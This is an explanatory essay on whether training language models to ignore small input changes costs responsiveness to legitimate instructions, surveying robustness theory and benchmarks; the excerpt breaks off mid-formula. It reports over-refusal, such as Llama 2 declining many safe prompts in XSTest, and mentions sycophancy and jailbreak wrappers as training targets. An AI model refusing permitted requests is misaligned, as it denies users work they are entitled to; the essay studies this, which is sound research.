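# Does training a model to ignore small input changes make it less responsive to legitimate instructions?

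## What local insensitivity is and what it might cost

A model is locally insensitive when small changes to its input have little effect on its output. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often train for this because people make typos, phrase the same request in many ways, and sometimes add text to a prompt to make the model misbehave. Suppose a hospital clerk writes, "You should include patients' names in the summary." Mistyping "include" as "inclde" shouldn't change the summary, but adding "not" after "should" ought to. Both changes are small, so training a model to ignore the missing letter might also make it more likely to ignore the "not".

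Responsiveness is how much a model's output changes when a legitimate change in the prompt calls for it. A change is legitimate if it comes from someone entitled to direct the model, usually its user or the developer who built a product on it. In prompt injection, the standard example of an illegitimate change, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email that the model should only read as data. A model could maximize insensitivity by giving every prompt the same reply, so the goal is a useful amount of insensitivity, and the dispute is over how much responsiveness the model loses in reaching it.

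### Fickle and obstinate errors

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, describe fickle and obstinate examples. Their definitions compare a model f with an oracle O, an imaginary judge that always gives the correct label, on an input x that the model labels correctly and an altered version x′. The model is fickle on x′ if its output changes although the input's meaning did not, so O(x′) = O(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x). It is obstinate on x′ if its output stays the same although the alteration calls for a different one, so O(x′) ≠ O(x) but f(x′) = f(x).

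One of their examples uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they trained to judge whether two questions have the same meaning. BERT correctly matched a question about the difference between analog and digital systems with a rewording of it. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" made it reject the match, a fickle error. When "difference" was replaced with "sameness", it made an obstinate error by still accepting the match, and its confidence rose from 92% to 98%. When Chen and colleagues trained such models on random synonym swaps, fickle errors became rarer and obstinate ones more common.

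Small input changes also affect the answers of larger models. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It wrongly answered yes, but answered correctly when the same question was in capital letters. Across seven models and three datasets, such changes lowered average accuracy by at most four percentage points. More answers changed than that figure suggests, because some went from wrong to right and partly offset those that went from right to wrong. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that typos modelled on real keyboard layouts consistently reduce performance, even in large models.

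Obstinate errors are also common in current models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among questions they had originally answered correctly, eight models gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. In the six open models, higher confidence in the original answer was associated with more repetition. Few users would ask questions like these, so the rates probably overstate how often models ignore a plain "do not".

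The models do register the word. Yoon and colleagues traced part of the effect in Google's Gemma 3 12B to an attention head, a component that draws information from earlier parts of the text. When the model handled the negation correctly, this head's attention to the words that identify the original answer ("Spain") fell from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated its original answer, it fell only from 38% to 17%. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly reports that negation shifts the odds between the two answers in a consistent direction, often without changing which one is more likely. It seems plausible that training that damps a model's reactions in general would weaken this signal further, though neither study tested that. The results do establish that obstinate errors can appear without special training, so finding them in a robustly trained model is little evidence that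 the training caused them without a comparison to the same model before that training.

### What counts as a small change

Calling an input change small requires a measure of distance between prompts. The simplest measure counts the characters or words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. By this measure, "The bill is now due" is one letter away from "The bill is not due", which means the opposite, but far from "Payment has become payable", which means about the same.

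A second measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Embeddings capture synonyms far better than edit counts do, but they capture negation poorly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a simple negation of it and with a paraphrase that human raters had scored at 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave them equal scores.

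That is only one sentence, and the embeddings did better in Cao's wider test. Among sentence pairs that people rated most alike (0.8 to 1), the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time. Among pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, it was closer about half the time. Part of the problem is the rating scale, which mostly measures whether two sentences share a topic, as a sentence and its negation do.

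The measure of closeness that people care about is meaning. Two prompts are close in meaning if a competent reader would want the same response to both. There is no formula for this, so a human or a machine has to judge it, and the judge has to know the task. For example, changing the capitalization doesn't matter in a question about calculus, but it does in a request to copy a password.

Chen and colleagues call the gap between a computable distance and the judge's verdict distance-oracle misalignment, a term borrowed from work on image classifiers. It occurs when a harmless rewording is further from the original than a change that reverses the right answer. Any radius that includes the rewording then also includes the reversal, so a model that gives the same answer to everything inside the radius must get the reversal wrong.

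### Sensitivity as a number

Once a researcher has picked a distance, the Lipschitz constant gives sensitivity a value. For a function f, it is the smallest K such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the bars stand for length, so that ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. If K is 2, moving the input by 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.2, whatever the direction.

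K describes the worst case over all inputs. The local version is the Jacobian J, a table of partial derivatives that shows how fast each output number changes with each input number at a given input x. For a small step δ, f(x + δ) is close to f(x) + Jδ. Unlike K, the Jacobian also shows how the effect of a step depends on its direction, since a network's output can change a lot after a step in one direction and hardly at all after a step in another.

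For a language model, the x in these formulas is the sequence of vectors that represents the prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. "Inclde" may split into different tokens from "include", so a typo that no reader would notice can be a large change in x. Adding "not" also makes the sequence longer, and measuring that change requires a convention for comparing sequences of different lengths.

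Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, put insensitivity directly into the training objective. An autoencoder is a network in two parts: an encoder f turns the input into an internal representation, and a decoder g tries to rebuild the input from it. They trained theirs to minimise, summed over the training examples,

L(x, g(f(x))) + λ · ‖J(x)‖²

Here L is the reconstruction error, ‖J(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian, and λ sets the penalty's weight. On its own, the penalty would be lowest for an encoder that maps every input to the same constant. The reconstruction term prevents this because a decoder cannot rebuild different inputs from identical representations. Rifai and colleagues hypothesised that the penalty reduces the encoder's sensitivity equally in all directions, while the reconstruction term preserves it along the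 directions in which real data vary.

A classifier that started from the contractive encoder made errors on 1.14% of handwritten digits, against 1.78% for one that started from a plain autoencoder. The contractive encoder's Jacobian was also about 24 times smaller on average. These results are weak evidence about prompts because the images were small and the network had only one hidden layer. The structure of the objective is more relevant. A penalty on sensitivity does not distinguish a typo from an added "not", so the rest of the training objective has to preserve useful responses.

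### Training for insensitivity

Adversarial training means training on inputs that someone has perturbed so as to make the model fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner layer searches a set S of allowed perturbations for the δ that most increases the model's loss, and the outer layer adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that loss. The correct answer y stays fixed, so choosing S means assuming that no perturbation in it should change the answer. For language models, the perturbation can be applied to the text, its embeddings or the network's internal activations.

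Randomized smoothing runs a model on many randomly perturbed copies of an input and takes the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the majority answer cannot change within a distance R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) of the input, called the certified radius. Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of copies that get the top answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.64. More noise can give a larger radius but obscures the input. On the ImageNet photographs, ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

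Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with added text as it would to the prompt without it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which is the same prompt with text added. The added text may be a cue, which points to an answer without giving evidence for it, such as a user's remark that they like option A. It may also be a jailbreak, which is text meant to talk the model out of a refusal. In one version of the training, the model learns to give the wrapped prompt the same reply it gave to the clean one. In another, it learns to match its internal activations on the two prompts.

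Consistency training aims to make a model invariant to a particular change in its input. An invariant function ignores that change but can respond to others by any amount, whereas a function with a small Lipschitz constant changes slowly in every direction. With two input numbers a and b, the function 100b is completely invariant to a, yet its Lipschitz constant is 100. The function 0.01a + 0.01b has a constant of about 0.014 and is invariant to neither number. In principle, a model could therefore ignore a user's stated preference for option A and still react sharply to the word "not". In practice, a network learns its invariance from a finite set of examples and may learn a broader one than its trainers intended. For example, some of Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak wrappers ask the model to play a role, as many honest users do, so a model trained to ignore those wrappers might also ignore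 legitimate role-play requests.

### What might suffer

Robustness research on language models often reports the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that produce the behaviour the developer meant to prevent. A model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero, so a more informative measure is selectivity, the ability to resist misleading input while still following correct or legitimate input. A loss of selectivity could appear in four places.

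**Instruction following** is the most obvious ability that might suffer. The usual test is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, drawn from 25 types. Strict scoring checks the response as written, while loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after the program removes bold or italic markers, the first line or the last line. GPT-4 satisfied every instruction in 77% of the prompts under strict scoring. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that later benchmarks, including FollowBench, IFBench and ComplexBench, use more varied and complicated constraints. IFEval is a weak test of this question because it does not pair each prompt with a nearly identical one that requires a different response,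 so a model could keep its score while getting worse at distinguishing "at least" from "at most".

**In-context learning** is when a model picks up a task from examples or facts in the prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, someone might show a model five customer messages labeled with a company's categories and ask it to label a sixth. We can test the model's responsiveness by swapping the labels in the examples and checking whether its answer swaps too.

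**Steerability** is how much a user or developer can change a model's style, role or stated values through a prompt. Attacks and legitimate requests are hardest to tell apart here, because the same request to play a villain can begin a short story or a jailbreak.

**Answering harmless requests** is the best measured of the four. Over-refusal means declining a request the model could have answered safely. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by minimal edits, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". Of these benchmarks, it is the closest to the example of the clerk's "not". Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues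 attribute this to over-sensitivity to particular words. It could equally be called an obstinate error, since the model still refuses when "a person" is changed to "a Python process".

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that XSTest has become too easy, because Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of its safe prompts properly. Their replacement has 80,000 safe prompts. To make them, they had one model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. The benchmark also has a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, and it includes 600 toxic prompts to detect models that agree to everything. Across 32 models, the ones that refused more toxic prompts also refused more safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the correlation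 cannot show that any particular method causes over-refusal.

### Three answers

One answer is that training a model to ignore small input changes must make it less responsive to legitimate instructions, because a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input applies to an added "not" as much as to a typo. Another is that it need not, because a model can ignore small changes around each prompt and still tell prompts apart, provided that those needing different responses are far enough from each other. A third is that the effect depends on which differences training treats as irrelevant, because the model becomes less responsive to the changes it learned to ignore and to whatever it mistakes for them.

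## The case that the cost is unavoidable

The argument that insensitivity must reduce responsiveness comes from research on image classifiers. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) starts with the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the same label. It argues that useful classifiers move toward this extreme when trained to ignore every change below a certain size, because the usual measures of size do not reflect how much a change alters an image's meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) generalizes the argument.

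### Why no radius works

Tramèr and colleagues use "oracle" for the function that gives each input its correct label. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than every input with a different label. Any failure of this condition is distance-oracle misalignment. Common distances fail this condition easily. When Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball, adding nearly invisible noise moved the image by 24.3 units of Euclidean distance, while turning the ball into a strawberry moved it by only 23.2. Most text embeddings also failed the condition, placing the polar bear headline closer to its negation than to its paraphrase.

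Suppose the hospital clerk's instruction to include patients' names is at distance 0.6 from its negation and 0.9 from a harmless rewording. If a developer trains the model to give the same answer everywhere within 0.5 of the instruction, the rewording falls outside that radius, and the model may make a fickle error on it. A radius of 1 covers the rewording but also the negation, so a model that meets this training target will include the names when the clerk asks it not to.

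Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing an aligned distance, which would solve this problem, is as hard as solving the task itself. With an aligned distance, one could keep a single labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that this label is right. A perfect classifier, in turn, provides an aligned distance, in which two inputs are 0 apart if they get the same label and 1 apart if they don't. For a chatbot, constructing an aligned distance between prompts would therefore require knowing how to answer them.

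### The limit on certified radii

The same conflict can be written as an inequality. Let f be a score with Lipschitz constant K, and suppose the model includes the patients' names when f is positive and omits them when it is negative. The original instruction x has f(x) = m and the negated one x′ has f(x′) = −m′, where m and m′ are positive, and the two are a distance d apart. For any prompt z at distance r from x,

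f(z) ≥ m − K · r

so the decision cannot change until r reaches m/K, which is the certified radius around x. The same reasoning gives m′/K around x′. The Lipschitz bound also applies to x and x′ themselves, so m + m′ ≤ K · d. Dividing by K gives

m/K + m′/K ≤ d

The two certified radii therefore add up to at most the distance between the prompts, for any K. With d = 0.6, they could be 0.3 each, or 0.5 and 0.1, but neither can reach the rewording at 0.9. If K is 2 and the developer requires a radius of 0.9 around x, then m must be at least 1.8. The score on the negated instruction is then at least 1.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the model still includes the names.

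Other kinds of certificate face the same limit, because two regions in which a model provably gives different answers cannot overlap. The inequality still allows the model to get all three prompts right, because its score could stay positive in the direction of the rewording and fall quickly in the direction of the negation. But no guarantee can cover the rewording based on its distance alone and still let the model follow the "not".

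A small K also limits how strongly the model can react. If f is the log-odds that the model includes the names, then with K = 2 the scores on the two prompts differ by at most 1.2. At best, the model would include the names about 65% of the time after the original instruction and 35% after the negated one. With K = 10, the figures would be 95% and 5%. Multiplying all the scores by a constant removes this limit but not the one on the radii.

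### Digits that change for people but not for the model

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. They tried to cause obstinate errors by building invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to change the correct label while the model keeps its original answer.

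To alter an 8, for instance, their program slightly rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits and picked the result closest to the 8, which might be a 3. It then divided the difference between the two images into regions and looked for the smallest set of regions that would make the 8 look like a 3, using a generative network to evaluate the candidates. Successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For a second distance, the largest change to any single pixel, the program moved each pixel toward the target digit by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand.

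Forty people then labelled the images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images with few changed pixels, and for 37 of the 100 in which pixels had changed in value by up to 0.4. They reached the same level of agreement on a new digit for 88% of the hand-edited images with the same 0.4 limit.

On the images that had changed for people, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label more often than five robust models did. When few pixels had changed, the ordinary network agreed 80% of the time and the robust models 27% to 58% of the time. For pixel changes of up to 0.4, the ordinary network agreed 51% of the time and the robust models 8% to 27%. All six models were 99% accurate on unaltered digits, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the difference.

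One model's developers had proved that it would label 87% of the test digits correctly and that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter those labels. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human judges only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but on images whose digit had changed, it guaranteed the original label, which was now wrong.

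Tramèr and colleagues attribute the high test accuracy to the tidiness of the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and clean, so in-between shapes are rare. The number of bright pixels, for example, predicts an 8 fairly well in MNIST and is hard to change with small perturbations, but it is not what makes a shape an 8. A model can rely on such features without losing test accuracy.

Their experiments also found extra obstinate errors that the geometry does not require. Misalignment forces an obstinate error only if the training radius exceeds the distance to an input with a different label. Yet models trained to withstand pixel changes of 0.2 did worse than the ordinary network on images altered by 0.3 or more, and even training at radii below 0.1 had some effect. The protection against fickle errors did not extend beyond the training radius in the same way. A model trained at 0.3 was 92% accurate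 under attacks of that size but 7% accurate under attacks of 0.4. The extra invariance seems to come from how networks learn, so better training might reduce it. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the models agree more with the human judges, though those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a better balance from retraining on both kinds of adversarial example at once, using 500 examples from a single attack algorithm.

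A related problem occurs in image classification. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". With changes held to the standard limit of 8/255 per pixel, the model got 2,629 of the 10,000 images wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then judged those images, and 727 no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of the 727, the model and most of the human judges chose the same new label. Roughly 280 of the model's counted errors were therefore reasonable responses to a changed image. The panel was tiny, but the result suggests that some changes alter an image's meaning even within a limit most researchers treat as safe.

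### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust training can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, and this can happen even if every perturbation is harmless. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with one strong feature, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak features that each carry a little information. The average of the weak features identifies the label more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all with tiny changes. They proved that a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

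δ · p / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. To do better, it has to give up some of the weak evidence.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 42% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 92% to 80%. The gap remains in later models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust image models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found average accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks that together cover 186 robust models. Losing accuracy is a different problem from becoming obstinate, and a model can do either without the other. The robust digit classifiers kept their accuracy and became obstinate, and the same happened with text.

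### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues tested the argument on language models. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with SAFER, a form of randomized smoothing for words that Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) developed. SAFER gives each word a list of close neighbours in an embedding space. During training, it replaces each word in a sentence with a random word from its list and keeps the correct label. The full method also classifies each new sentence by smoothing's majority vote.

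The certificate depends on how much the lists overlap. If a word and its synonym have nearly the same list, random copies of a sentence look much the same whichever word it contains, so the vote cannot change much. If the overlap guarantees that no synonym substitution can change any label's share of the vote by more than q, the majority answer cannot change when its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2q. With q = 0.3, the lead must exceed 60 percentage points, so the answer is guaranteed to hold with a vote of 90% to 10% but not with a vote of 75% to 25%.

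Longer lists make the model smoother but eventually less accurate. Ye and colleagues trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy fell from 88% with lists of up to 20 words to 68% with lists of up to 1,000. The share of reviews with a certified correct answer peaked at 81% with lists of up to 100 words.

Chen and colleagues first used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Their synonym attack could replace any number of words and succeeded if the model's answer changed, while their antonym attack could replace only one word and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. Both attacks searched for replacements that would make the model fail, so their success rates don't measure how often typical edits would do so.

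SAFER training cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from about 36% to 11%, but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. Accuracy on the original sentences barely changed for BERT and fell by about 1.5 percentage points for RoBERTa. With smaller training batches, synonym attacks succeeded less often and antonym attacks more often, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the model was overfitting to the synonym examples.

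The size of the effect varied by task. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT fell from 21% to 5%, while that of antonym attacks rose from 45% to 50%. On SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the rate for synonym attacks fell from 27% to 4% and the rate for antonym attacks rose only from 70% to 72%. In the test closest to the clerk's "not", the researchers added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym. They found a trade-off on the Quora questions but no significant one on MNLI.

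The training method mattered too. Chen and colleagues also tried A2T, a conventional adversarial training method that gives less protection than SAFER. On MNLI, it reduced the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT to 22% and left that of antonym attacks at about the level of ordinary training. On the Quora questions, it reduced the success rates of both kinds of attack on BERT, from 45% to 36% for antonym attacks. These A2T figures have no error ranges, unlike most of the others. Still, they suggest that training can reduce fickle errors without a matching rise in obstinate ones.

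### Training against both errors

Chen and colleagues responded to their own result with Balanced Adversarial Training, which uses both synonym and antonym examples. The better of its two versions adds the following term to the usual training loss:

max(0, d(x, x_f) + μ − d(x, x_o))

Here x_f is the sentence with synonyms substituted, x_o is the sentence with an antonym substituted, and d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two sentences. The term is zero once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin μ. The model therefore learns a distance that better reflects differences in meaning, instead of learning to ignore all changes that are small by a measure chosen in advance.

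On MNLI, compared with ordinary training, this lowered the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT to about 34% and that of synonym attacks to about 26%, without reducing accuracy. RoBERTa's results were similar, at 33% and 28%. On the Quora questions, both rates for BERT were about 16%.

The model was less robust to synonym attacks than it was after SAFER, which had cut their success rate to 11%. Chen and colleagues therefore say their method improves the trade-off but don't claim that it removes it. In the other version of the method, which weights the two kinds of example separately, giving the synonym examples more weight made antonym attacks more successful. The tests used the same kinds of substitution as the training, so they don't show whether a model trained on antonyms would respond to a changed number or an added "unless".

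Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, tried a similar remedy on image classifiers, also using a learned distance. They reported preliminary improvements against both kinds of attack.

### Where the argument binds

The limit on the radii holds for any distance measure, but its values depend on the measure. Suppose a learned distance puts the clerk's rewording at 0.2 from the original instruction and the negation at 1.5. A certified radius of 0.3 around the original now covers the rewording and leaves a radius of up to 1.2 for the negation. Finding an aligned distance is provably as hard as finding a perfect classifier, which rules out a complete solution. But partial alignment already helps, and modern language models can often recognize which prompts mean the same thing.

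Loss of responsiveness is harder to avoid with certification. An attacker edits text, so a useful guarantee has to cover a set of edits that someone can define and check, such as all substitutions from a synonym list. If one of those edits calls for a different answer, a certificate for the whole set guarantees that the model will fail to change its answer when it should. Using another neural network to measure the distance between prompts would not help much unless someone could also prove how far each edit can move a prompt by that measure.

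Geometry probably doesn't explain most of the rise in antonym errors. Ye and colleagues built their word lists from embeddings that had been adjusted to keep antonyms apart, and Chen and colleagues followed their method of choosing synonyms. If the adjustment worked, the lists contained few antonyms, so the model was rarely trained to ignore them. The model seems to have learned more broadly that single words matter less, much as the digit classifiers became too invariant at small radii. This side effect may be common, but the theorem does not make it unavoidable, and the A2T results suggest that it depends on the training method.

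The text experiments also used small classifiers that choose between two or three labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the right label. The antonym success rates are therefore probably too high, though this matters less when comparing training methods. A chatbot differs more fundamentally, because its developers also train it to follow instructions. That training rewards the model for responding to a "not", whereas SAFER gave BERT no examples in which changing one word changed the correct answer.

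## The case that smoothness costs nothing or helps

A proof and a set of experiments support the view that a model can become less sensitive to small input changes without becoming less responsive to instructions. The proof shows that some functions are both insensitive and accurate, provided that inputs needing different answers are far enough apart. In the experiments, language models did better on ordinary tests after training on slightly perturbed inputs.

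### How far apart image classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between differently labelled images in four standard datasets, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks in robustness experiments usually change a pixel by at most 0.031. For MNIST, the figures were 0.737 and 0.1. The smallest gap, in a set of photographed house numbers, was 0.094 after the team excluded three duplicate or noisy images, which is still three times the usual attack size.

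Classes are r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues proved that such data always allow a classifier that is right on every input and stays right within a distance r of it. To tell 3s from 8s, for example, let d₃(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest possible 3 and d₈(x) the distance to the nearest possible 8. Then define

f(x) = (d₃(x) − d₈(x)) / 2r

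and answer "8" when f is positive. For a real 8, d₈ is zero and d₃ is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving the image by a distance s changes d₃ and d₈ by at most s each, so f changes by at most s/r and cannot reach zero until s reaches r. When a 3 and an 8 are exactly 2r apart, the certified radii around them add up to 2r, the most that the limit on certified radii allows.

This result doesn't contradict the proof by Tsipras and colleagues, because the two classes in their task overlap. Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes are separated and that current training methods cause the trade-off. In their experiments, adversarial training and two related methods produced the smoothest and most robust networks, which did much better on training images than on new ones. Combining the two related methods with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training,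 narrowed that gap and raised test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty of robust classification to poor generalization and emphasizes the amount of training data.

The measured distances probably overstate how far apart the classes are, because tidy datasets contain few ambiguous images. Tramèr and colleagues edited MNIST digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and most of the edited digits looked like a different digit to people. Recognizable digits with different labels can therefore be within 0.4 of each other, which lowers the largest possible r for MNIST from about 0.37 to at most 0.2.

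### Prompts one word apart

The main objection to applying this theorem to language models is that prompts lack the separation that images have. The hospital clerk's instruction to include patients' names is one word away from its negation. If distance is the number of words changed, then 2r is 1, so the theorem guarantees the right answer only after changes of up to half a word, which means no changes at all.

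Defenders of smoothness can reply that the theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the distance between a model's internal representations of two prompts. A network could learn a layer that places the clerk's instruction far from its negation and close to its rewordings and misspellings, and then be smooth from that layer onward. Any model that responds correctly to the "not" must separate the instruction from its negation somewhere before its output.

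The layers that separate the two instructions have to be sensitive, however. If the prompts start 0.6 apart and end up 1.5 apart, those layers have a Lipschitz constant of at least 2.5. A guarantee for the later layers protects against typos only if the early layers keep a prompt with a typo close to the original prompt. The distance between the two instructions at the input hasn't changed, so the limit on certified radii still applies there.

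The reply therefore shows that a model could be both responsive and smooth in its later layers, but not that current models are. Cao's results on negated sentences are discouraging, but they come from embedding models, which developers build to compare texts, not to follow instructions. Better evidence would come from repeating Yang and colleagues' measurements on a chatbot's internal representations of prompts that differ by a "not".

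### Dividing every score by the same number

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, defend networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which other researchers had considered too limited to be accurate. Every network of the kind they study has a finite Lipschitz constant K, and dividing all its scores by K brings the constant down to 1. Suppose K is 100 and the network scores a photograph 50 for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 10 for "horse". Dividing by 100 gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so "cat" still wins. The top answer stays the same for every other input too, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. Its resistance to attack doesn't change either, because the top answer's lead shrinks by the same factor as the constant.

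A bound on K therefore limits how steeply the scores change but not where the boundaries between answers lie. Béthune and colleagues demonstrated this by randomly labeling the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A network with K = 1 learned these labels with 99.96% accuracy, which requires extremely irregular boundaries.

Training has to move a classifier's boundaries to make it more robust, and this can lower accuracy. Béthune and colleagues showed that a classifier's accuracy limits how large its certified radii can be, and that accepting more errors allows larger radii. They measured robustness by the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative when the answer is wrong. They proved that a classifier that maximizes this average can be wrong almost half the time on a two-class task, even if the classes don't overlap.

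The training loss determines which kind of classifier the network becomes. For labels y of +1 and −1, the usual loss is

−log σ(y · τ · f(x))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, and τ is a multiplier that most software sets to 1. A network with a small Lipschitz constant can't produce large scores, so at τ = 1 the loss keeps rewarding wider margins on examples it already gets right. In a toy task where a tenth of each class formed a separate cluster, networks trained with a low τ treated that cluster as noise and ignored it. A high τ gave a better fit. With a well-chosen multiplier, a small network with a constant of 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

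### Why rescaling helps a language model less

A classifier only needs the right answer to have the highest score, whereas a language model usually turns its scores into probabilities and samples from them. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the model chooses among 50,000 tokens and the right one scores 15 points higher than each of the others. Its probability is then about 98.5%. Dividing every score by 10 cuts the lead to 1.5 points and the probability to less than 0.01%. The right token still has the highest score, but text sampled from these probabilities would be gibberish.

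Always choosing the top token or multiplying the scores by 10 before sampling would avoid the problem, but the multiplication would also restore the original sensitivity of the probabilities. To judge how strongly a chatbot can react, one therefore needs to know the multiplier as well as the bound on the scores.

Béthune and colleagues concede that the bound makes networks less expressive on regression tasks, where the output has to match particular numbers. Language modelling is partly a regression task, because training rewards accurate probabilities as well as the right top token. Anyone who trains a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, under a sensitivity bound therefore has to choose both the bound and the multiplier.

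### Training on perturbed embeddings

The empirical argument began with small language models. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied adversarial training to token embeddings. The method searches for a harmful perturbation in several steps, then applies the average of the weight updates calculated at each step. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, this raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8.

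Zhu and colleagues also checked that the method made RoBERTa less sensitive. For sentences that all the compared models classified correctly, they searched for the small perturbation that increased the loss the most. The median increase was 41% to 77% smaller than after ordinary training, depending on the task. The largest reduction was on CoLA, a test of whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Changing a single word can change the correct answer, yet RoBERTa's score rose from 67.6 to 71.1. This is good evidence that a model can become smoother around its embeddings without becoming less responsive to individual words.

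Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added an explicit smoothness penalty to the usual training loss:

λ · average of [ max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x̃), f(x)) ]

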